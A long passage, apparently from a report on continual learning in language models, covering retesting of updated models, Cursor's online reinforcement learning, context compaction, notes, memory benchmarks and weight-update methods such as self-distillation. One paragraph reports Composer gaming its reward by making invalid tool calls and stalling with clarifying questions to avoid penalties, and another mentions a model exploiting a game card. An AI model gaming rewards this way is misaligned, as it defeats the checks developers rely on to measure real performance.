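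The opposing view is that developers can test models as often as they change them. *RADE* (2026) recommends checking every update against a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and measuring drift as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)),

the probability that the old and new versions treat a request x differently, for instance by answering it where the other refuses. Drift isn't necessarily bad, but it tells engineers which requests to inspect. It misses cases where both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong, so *RADE* pairs it with tests of correctness.

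*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds a trial stage, in which the new version runs alongside the old one or serves a small part of the traffic before it takes over. If warning signs appear, the operator stops the learning or restores the earlier version. According to the survey, there is still little direct evidence for automatic re-certification of systems that keep changing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that stricter checks also delay useful updates, and suggests reserving the strictest for systems whose mistakes do the most harm.

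Retesting is much more practical for shared weights than for private ones. If an automatic set of tests costs $100 to run, checking one shared model every five hours costs about $500 a day, while checking a million adapters every night would cost $100 million a day. A company could test only a sample, or limit how far an adapter may change the model's behaviour, but it would know less about each user's version than about a frozen model. Human safety reviews are slower than automatic tests and couldn't keep up with either schedule.

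Freezing the weights doesn't keep old tests valid forever. *Continual Learning in Practice* (2019) observed that checks made at deployment expire because the data a model receives keep changing. An agent with frozen weights can also behave differently after someone edits its instructions, stored notes or tools, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends the same testing for those changes. The need for testing is therefore a strong reason not to update weights without supervision, particularly for each user separately, but a weaker reason for a developer not to update one model often.

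### Systems that do retrain

The coding company Cursor has updated two of its deployed models using data from their use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor trained it on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. They noted that other providers typically released a new model every few months.

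They explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours showing it only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted those it made 28% more often.

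Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, has a harder signal to learn from. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In Cursor's own comparison on live traffic, the training produced modest gains, raising the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cutting dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

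Training on live feedback also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a penalty. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. They argue that such behaviour is easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, but somebody still has to monitor the model for it.

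Composer is also a capable model. Version 2.5 outperformed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their lower reasoning settings on one index of coding tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. So a company can keep updating the weights of a useful language model while it is deployed, at least when there is one shared model, a lot of feedback and an automatic test before each release.

Each update to Composer is based on the average of many users' reactions, so a correction that matters to a single firm would have almost no effect. Composer's updates therefore do not show that an assistant can learn one office's rules. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

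Recommender systems come closer than language models do to learning about individuals. A Transformer article cites social media feeds as a partial example of AI that already learns continually, since they adjust to a user's interests in real time. These feeds avoid several difficulties that language models face. Every click or skipped video gives some feedback, and a system can represent a user's tastes with a short list of numbers instead of a separate network. However, a feed can learn what keeps people watching without learning whether it is good for them. The article also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who fears that a fast, personal feedback loop into a company's AI would invite "dystopian outcomes".

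Factories have simpler reasons to retrain their models. Materials and machine settings change, and an inspection soon shows whether a part is sound. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) simulated such changes for a model that predicts weld quality. It compared a frozen model with one that trained on all new labelled data, using replay, and one that trained only when the data looked unfamiliar. The selective model eventually did about as well as the one that trained on everything. The software company MVTec (2025) sells a tool that adapts image-inspection models, typically with five to ten new images, and advertises it as resistant to catastrophic forgetting. These models do narrow jobs, and their owners decide what counts as a correct answer.

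In late 2026, no leading general-purpose assistant appeared to update a separate set of weights for each user. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Both store this information outside the weights. First Person Labs, the startup in the headline, hopes to make models more personal than this.

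Some companies do train weights for a whole organisation. Engram, a startup founded in 2025, trains pretrained models on a customer's own information, as AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes. Its founders want a model to know a company as well as an employee of several years does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Engram also still uses written records. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), it gave models a fixed set of notes and used reinforcement learning to train them to use those notes well, which raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points.

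## Learning from context and stored notes, and how well it works

Engram's notes rely on in-context learning, which lets a model with frozen weights get better at a job if software gives it the right text from earlier work. Methods for supplying that text differ in how much of the earlier work they preserve and how much they cost.

### Keeping the whole history

In-context learning depends on a calculation called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

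aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d).

Here q is the new token's query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the length of the lists. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its share and adds up the results. If three tokens have scaled inner products of 3, 0 and 0, their shares are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%, so the result comes mostly from the value of the best match.

This is how the office manager's correction could affect the rest of Monday's invoices. As the assistant wrote the top of each invoice, its queries could match the keys of the words "order number" earlier in the conversation, and the values of those words changed what it wrote.

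Keeping the whole conversation preserves the evidence behind each lesson, but it takes a lot of memory. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and the space they need is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation within a layer, and the head size is the length of the lists each one uses. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A million tokens take up 328 GB. By comparison, the earlier estimate for a private adapter for a trillion-weight model was about 4 GB, regardless of how much its user had taught it.

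The text itself is small, since a million tokens of English fit into a few megabytes. A company can therefore save the text and have the model reread it at the start of each session, which saves storage but takes more computation. Because each token attends to all the tokens before it, reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per attention head. A million-token history takes 10,000 times as many comparisons as a 10,000-token one. Developers can reduce the computation and storage needed by limiting how far back some layers attend, by storing fewer or smaller keys and values, or by training a compact substitute for a long text.

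Even a long context can fill up before a job is finished. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better at an obscure, card-based board game with practice. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a model with a 250,000-token context limit runs out of space several times before finishing.

### Compaction

When the context window is nearly full, the scaffolding can replace the session so far with a summary. In the model above, replacing 250,000 tokens with a summary of 5,000 would cut the stored keys and values from 82 GB to 1.6 GB. Everything the summary leaves out is lost unless the scaffolding has saved it elsewhere. The model also has to choose what to leave out before it is clear what will be needed later, which is why Patel's coding assistant undid an improvement.

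A summary can work better than a longer history. In August 2026, Epoch AI compared compaction, or summarizing the history, at 250,000 tokens with compaction at around 90% of each model's maximum. With the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. By September, Epoch had found that only the Fable models benefited significantly from the higher limit. The other models may have made poor use of a very full window, but the scores don't establish the cause.

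The method of compaction also affects performance. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared its own method of managing context with several others, using a model with 27 billion weights and a 32,000-token limit. On one set of coding tasks, its method solved 73.7%, compared with 67.0% for summaries of the kind OpenAI's Codex uses. On another set, the two methods tied, but the new one needed 70% as much computation.

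### Retrieval, notes and skill files

Retrieval keeps records outside the model and copies only the relevant ones into the context window. The software usually turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the new request and picks the records whose lists match it best. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0, a memory system that extracts memories from each step of the work. In that test, Mem0 retrieved the ten most relevant memories for each new step.

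Storage of this kind takes few resources and keeps the context short, but the model can't use a record that the search misses. For example, a request to "bill the client for March" may not look similar enough to a note about order numbers for the search to find it.

An agent can also write notes for itself and read them all at the start of each session. *CLIN* (2023), an early example, used a frozen language model to carry out tasks in a simulated science laboratory. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model writes reflections on its attempts. Its notes also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points. ACE, a more recent system, updates a "playbook" of lessons after each task.

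Notes take up few tokens, but they record a conclusion without most of the evidence for it. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing a game about combining ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the agent's memory system added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full history could have seen that only one combination had failed.

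Notes can also get worse as they accumulate. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes agents that keep answering fluently after losing the exact value they need. An outside auditor of Epoch's board-game test found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them.

A skill file is a note about how to do a type of task, sometimes with code the agent can rerun. It preserves a procedure well, and the agent needs to load it only for that type of task. The difficulty is knowing which tasks a skill applies to. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave an agent twelve rounds of code repairs from several recurring families of tasks. With the same skills, the agent's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved each skill only for the family of tasks that skill came from.

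In a further 27 comparisons, separating the skills by family beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning. A lesson from one task had damaged performance on another, much as in catastrophic forgetting, even though no weights had changed. An agent with frozen weights keeps what the model learned in training but can still lose what it learned afterwards. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process that made them also guarded against regressions.

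### Continual Learning Bench

A rising score does not prove that an agent has learned, because the later tasks may simply be easier. Nor does a high one, because a strong model may have known how to do the work already. Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, to separate learning from both. It contains 301 problems in six series:

- **Software:** fix 19 bugs, nine in one Python project and then ten in another.
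- **Databases:** answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews with cryptic column names.
- **Radio:** map the occupied channels in a radio band over 90 scans, although transmitters can fall silent for long periods.
- **Epidemiology:** estimate survival in 36 groups of patients from five studies of a fictional disease, each with its own biases and its own names for the data.
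- **Poker:** play 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits that a good player could exploit.
- **Sales:** make 12 annual forecasts for three furniture stores, seeing only one store's past year each time.

The problems in a series share a structure that the model could not have learned in pretraining. In the database, for example, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. Nobody tells the agent this, so it has to find out by running queries. Two or three specialists checked whether each series was realistic and whether experience should help.

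Some of the rules change midway. After the twentieth database question, a new column appears with updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier still gets a price, but an outdated one. In the poker series, the opponent changes four times, and two of the changes bring back an earlier opponent.

Asawa and colleagues ran every system in two ways, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before each problem. They then calculated

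normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If experience raises a system's score from 0.40 to 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. The table gives the average gain over the six series, with 95% confidence intervals from five runs, except for Codex, which was run once. "Plain context" means the model saw the whole history as long as it fitted, and "notepad" means it wrote and revised its own notes.

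| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
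| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

On average, every system improved with experience. Asawa and colleagues also conclude that plain context outperforms systems built to manage memory. This fits the results for ACE, which cost the most and gained 8.6%, but not those for Mem0, which matched plain context with the same model at the same cost. The table supports only the weaker claim that elaborate memory brought no reliable advantage when most of the history could fit in the context window. Plain context would not be an option for a history spanning months.

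Claude Code compacts its history automatically and still came close to plain context with the same model. It gained 65.1% on sales and 43.6% on the database, more than any plain-context system did on either. Some of these gains may not come from remembering the conversation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a comparison with a reset agent can combine the effects of conversation history, tools and external memory. In the sales series, files stay in the workspace from one forecast to the next, so an agent can reuse its own programs and data.

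The benefit of experience also varied widely by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, experience helped most with sales and radio, and hardly at all with poker, software and epidemiology. The specialists had judged that the five disease studies contained a learnable pattern, but no system found it.

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity. They measured stability on the first problem after each change of conditions, when the agent has to rely on earlier knowledge because it has no feedback on the new conditions yet. They measured plasticity on the problems that follow. In poker, the first hand against each new opponent counts towards stability and the later hands towards plasticity.

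The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, meaning they improved under one set of conditions and lost the benefit when those conditions changed. GPT-5.4 usually still had the earlier text in its context, so it probably failed to use the text rather than losing it. However, the stability measure is rough because the database series contains only one change.

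Agents also held on to outdated or mistaken beliefs. They often settled on a wrong idea of how the database worked and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Agents with plain context relied too much on recent problems and too little on older ones that had become relevant again.

In some of the series, no learner could get a perfect score, so the gains look smaller than they are. In the database series, an agent would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without any exploratory queries. In the radio series, it would have to list all 13 channels from the first scan, when several have barely transmitted. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the agent missed three quarters of what it could have learned. Human scores would give a better standard, and Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page mentions work on collecting them for some tasks.

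The series are also short, at 12 to 120 problems, and an office assistant may handle that many in a week. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's weights. The models date from early 2026, and in November the public leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, with no scores for the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models. The leaderboard's figures differ somewhat from those in the paper. Plain context and Claude Code tie on the leaderboard at 24.1%, and Mem0 beats plain context with GPT-5.4 by 22.4% to 18.9%.

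### Other tests of learning across tasks

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, used longer series of 100 tasks each in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. They put easier tasks first and chose an order that let agents reuse skills. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. They tested three models and compared each with a version that started afresh on every task. Among tasks where both versions produced a valid answer, experience raised the average score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject.

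To find out whether the skill files caused the improvement, Guan and colleagues also tested two of the models on three subjects with the history and feedback but no skill files. The average score was 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with plain history and 0.582 with skill files. Plain history closed about 22% of the gap between the score without experience and a perfect score, close to the best results on Continual Learning Bench. Skill files helped where an answer had to match exactly, but plain history usually did better on open-ended work.

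Some of these gains may come from learning how to present an answer. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex got 32% of the exact-match questions right without experience and 86% with it. A model can improve a lot on such questions by learning which answer format the grader accepts. Learning the format is useful on a job, where employers also have conventions, but it is a smaller achievement than learning medicine.

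In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, and the other started afresh on each one. Besides the final result, they measured the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a solution scoring 0.8 after six minutes averages 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64, while one that takes fifteen minutes to find it averages 0.40.

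By this measure of speed, experience improved all five agents' scores by between 3.0 and 21.3 points on a scale of 100. It hardly changed the final results of four agents, which ended between 0.9 points lower and 0.4 higher, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 7.6 points higher. On average, agents with experience led those without by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 at the deadline. An agent without experience could usually work out within half an hour what an experienced agent remembered.

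This conflicts less with the other benchmarks than it seems to. Continual Learning Bench also measures speed in its database and software series, where it rewards an agent for needing fewer steps. Experience matters more to the final result when an agent can't rediscover the lesson in time, or at all. For example, the manager's assistant could spend all of Tuesday on an invoice without working out that the firm wants the order number at the top.

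Qin and colleagues also tested whether relevant lessons helped more than irrelevant ones. They gave agents summaries of experiments from either earlier problems in the same series or an unrelated series. For three of the four agents, the relevant summaries improved the first solution but slowed the search that followed. They didn't consistently improve the final result. Agents sometimes applied an old lesson where it no longer held. Qin and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

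*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a chip design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

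These scores do not measure learning, because the benchmark has no comparison with an agent that resets between tasks. A system that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each level would clear 46% of the levels and complete 24% of the tasks, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. The later levels are harder and depend on earlier work, so Opus 5 may well have learned something. But the benchmark is better evidence of how hard long tasks are to finish than of how well agents learn from them.

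Whether memory appears to help can also depend on the choice of tasks. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of task series. One was designed so that later tasks could reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, and the other left this to chance. The designed series clearly separated good memory designs from poor ones. In the other kind, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made the agent worse. A job contains both kinds of work, so a benchmark in which every task builds on the last may overstate the benefit of memory.

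In these studies, experience usually helps, and more complicated memory doesn't reliably help more. *SCLATE* (2026) supports both findings with tests of ten models over 346 rounds of work. Every form of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to agent software that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

### Whether stronger models learn more

Several of these benchmarks suggest that stronger models start with higher scores but gain less. On Continual Learning Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, though their confidence intervals overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained much less than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, and their intervals do not overlap. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Opus 4.7 had the highest average score without experience and the smallest average gain. Qin and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained less than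 the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on both their first and final solutions.

A strong model has less left to learn about tasks that resemble its training data, as most law, finance and machine-learning problems do. Raw score gains can also understate how much a strong model improves. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 gains more points than one that goes from 0.80 to 0.90, but the first closes 25% of its gap to a perfect score and the second closes 50%. Neither explanation accounts for the results on Continual Learning Bench, which adjusts for room for improvement and hides facts that no model could know in advance. The models tested there seem to have differed in how well they used their history, in a way that general ability did not predict.

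Results for newer models are different. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Eleven models played each game five or ten times, using the same agent software, which let them keep records between attempts. Learning gain was a model's average score in its last two or three attempts minus its average in the first two or three, on a 100-point scale.

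| Model | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The five models with the highest average scores gained between 19.8 and 25.2 points, and the other six gained between 9.2 and 17.1. This is partly because improving more raises a model's average. Subtracting half the gain from the average gives a rough estimate of each model's starting score, about 50 for Opus 5.5 and 18 for GPT-5 Mini. Opus 5.5 therefore started higher and also learned more. GPT-5 Mini sometimes made no use of feedback, for instance when it chose dishes for a king by their position on the menu.

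Li and colleagues also compared ways of keeping experience between games. Keeping the full history worked better than four more elaborate methods with Kimi K3, but some of those methods did slightly better with Opus 5. With either model, an agent that kept nothing between games did not improve meaningfully, so the gains came from the memory.

The best human results had an average peak of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But the five best players averaged 47.1 over all their games, well below Opus 5.5, and their learning gain of 17.1 was also smaller than the model's. People tried more varied strategies, while agents often settled for one that partly worked. Agents could also learn more slowly when the characters or layout changed between games, even if the rules stayed the same.

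Epoch's board-game test shows a similar improvement within a few months. A model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it achieves in the better of two games. Epoch measures learning by comparing the score after eight practice games with the score without practice. In July 2026, the difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

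Their overall scores also rose. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median of the people Epoch paid to learn the game, and occasionally as high as the best of them. Astra had found a card that let it avoid most of the game's difficulties, so Epoch banned the card.

Epoch also let models play 18 games instead of ten, but stopped in September after consistently finding no benefit. An employee, by contrast, would normally keep improving well after the tenth attempt. The 18-game runs predate the results for Opus 5.5, so the newest models may be able to use a longer history.

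## Methods that write experience into the weights

An agent that depends on notes must reread them every session, and it can use only what fits in its context window. Training the same experience into the weights would remove both limits. To do this, a developer has to turn the experience into training examples and decide which weights those examples may change. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this and have tested them mostly on small models.

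### Training data that the model writes itself

Fine-tuning a model on just the text of a passage can teach it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the text. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training and 33.5% afterwards.

SEAL first has the model write its own training data, called a self-edit, which is usually a list of statements that follow from the passage. Given the office manager's rule about order numbers, a model might write that an invoice without an order number is incomplete, or that it should ask for a missing number before sending the invoice. The developers then train a low-rank adapter on these sentences.

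An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits:

1. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits.
2. Each self-edit trains a separate copy of the model, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ stands for the current weights, SE for the self-edit and SFT for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The developers keep the self-edit that produced the best copy for each passage, and fine-tune the original model to write more like it.

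The aim is to maximise the average reward, E[r(SE, τ, θ)], where SE is a self-edit, τ is the set of questions and θ is the model's weights. The reward r is 1 if the self-edit is worth keeping and 0 otherwise.

After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's self-edits raised its accuracy to 47.0%, compared with 39.7% without reinforcement learning and 46.3% with self-edits written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Changing the prompt helped at least as much. When the researchers asked for several rewritten versions of the passage instead of a list of implications, accuracy was 49.4% before any reinforcement learning and 55.6% after it. Even 55.6% is modest, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model could understand easily when they were in its context window.

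Zweiger and colleagues also applied eight self-edits in a row, with nothing to protect earlier learning. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. When they instead trained on self-edits for 200 passages together, accuracy was 43.8%. Mixing the material had also prevented forgetting in the 1989 experiments.

The outer loop takes a lot of computation. One round required 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end processors. The loop also needs questions with known answers, which are rare in office work. Once trained this way, though, a model can write self-edits for new passages without such questions.

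The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, using a model with 1 billion weights. Here a self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and set up the training. Self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, against 20% without the outer loop. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because they were known to be solvable with suitable training.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that improves the scaffolding. But like SEAL, the paper limits self-edits to training data and training settings.

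### Learning to act as if the notes were there

A model often performs well with an example in its context window and badly without it. Self-distillation trains the model without the example to behave like the same model with it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The "student" sees only a request x, while the "teacher" also sees an expert's demonstration c of how to handle it. The student writes an answer, and at every token training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

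L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)),

where π_θ(· | x) stands for the student's probabilities, π(· | x, c) for the teacher's, and D_KL for the KL divergence between them. In practice, the researchers got the best results with the two distributions the other way round.

Suppose the assistant puts the order number at the top of an invoice 95% of the time when it can see the manager's correction, and 10% of the time when it can't. If we treat the placement as a single choice between the top and anywhere else, the loss is 0.1 log(0.1/0.95) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.4. The loss reaches zero when the assistant puts the number at the top 95% of the time without seeing the correction.

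In self-distillation, the student trains on its own answers, which tends to reduce forgetting. Unlike reinforcement learning, self-distillation can teach the student a name it would never guess, because it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including ones the student didn't choose.

The teacher has to improve along with the student, but not too quickly. Keeping the teacher at its original weights gave worse results, and giving it the student's latest weights made training unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore update the teacher's weights φ after each step by φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ, where θ is the student's weights and α is between 0.01 and 0.05, so that the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's recent weights.

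Researchers taught a model with 7 billion weights three skills separately and measured its general ability with six standard tests, on which it averaged 65.5% before this training.

| New skill | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | General tests after ordinary fine-tuning | General tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
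| Using software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than ordinary fine-tuning did and lowered general ability by at most one point on average. Instruction following dropped more after the chemistry training, from 74.3% to 66.8%, though ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 35.3%. In a further experiment, a model trained with self-distillation learned all three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill once training on the next began.

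The method also taught the model new facts. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. After training on the articles alone, the model answered 9% of questions with every detail right. It reached 80% with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 89% with self-distillation. A model with frozen weights that was always given the correct article scored 91%, so self-distillation nearly matched perfect retrieval on these facts.

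Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from context. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points, respectively. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. Student models also reproduced quirks of their teachers' output, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text.

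The method needs good demonstrations, which is its main limitation for learning on the job. The medical training set had about 20,000 examples, whereas an office manager may correct an assistant only once, without explaining why. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Changing a few slots in a large memory

Even good training data can cause forgetting if every example changes weights that the whole network uses. In 1991, French tried to reduce the overlap between inputs by making each one activate only a few hidden units. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues applied a similar idea to a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

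They replaced one of its 22 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights rather than numbers computed from the current text. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys match best and combines their values. It does this in four parallel look-ups of 32 slots each, which use a tiny part of the memory.

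Updating every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of them help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot i a score:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)].

Here c(i) is how often the new batch uses the slot, B is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and n(i) is the number of those batches that use the slot. The formula comes from document search, where it picks out words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere. Training changes only the values of the slots with the highest scores.

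For example, suppose two slots each account for 0.4% of the new batch's memory use. If all 1,000 general batches use the first slot, its score is 0.004 × log(1001/1001) = 0, so training doesn't update it. If only nine batches use the second slot, its score is 0.004 × log(1001/10), or about 0.018, and it becomes a candidate for updating.

To test the method, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact and updating up to 500 slots at a time. The model's score on other general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with a low-rank adapter and 89% with full fine-tuning, although it learned about the same amount with all three methods. In a second test, on 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia articles, the sparse method again learned as much as the others while forgetting less.

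The gap in the first test is probably real, but the percentages exaggerate its importance. The ordinary model appears to have started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on the held-out questions, so even a large percentage drop was small in absolute terms. The researchers also trained their own sparse method with plain gradient descent and the other two with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, one adapter lost about a third of its held-out score instead of 71%, but it also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts compared with more than 0.7 in the main runs.

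The model could learn a fact by updating very few slots. For example, one trivia fact was that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The question and all its paraphrases shared 169 slots, but updating 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

This method requires a model with a memory layer, which most language models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, a model trained with full fine-tuning learned little and became much worse at solving school mathematics problems.

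### A trained cache for one body of text

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train something small to load alongside them. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keys and values that attention stores for a long text with a much smaller, trained set. This set, called a cartridge, is something between weights and context, because gradient descent produces it but the model reads it as if it were earlier text.

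If C is a body of text and Z is the cartridge for it, the aim is that for any question q,

F_Z(· | q) ≈ F(· | C, q),

meaning that the model with the cartridge should give the same probabilities as the model with the whole text in its context window. Training the cartridge to predict the text itself doesn't achieve this. It let the model recite the text perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model became worse at answering other kinds of questions about it.

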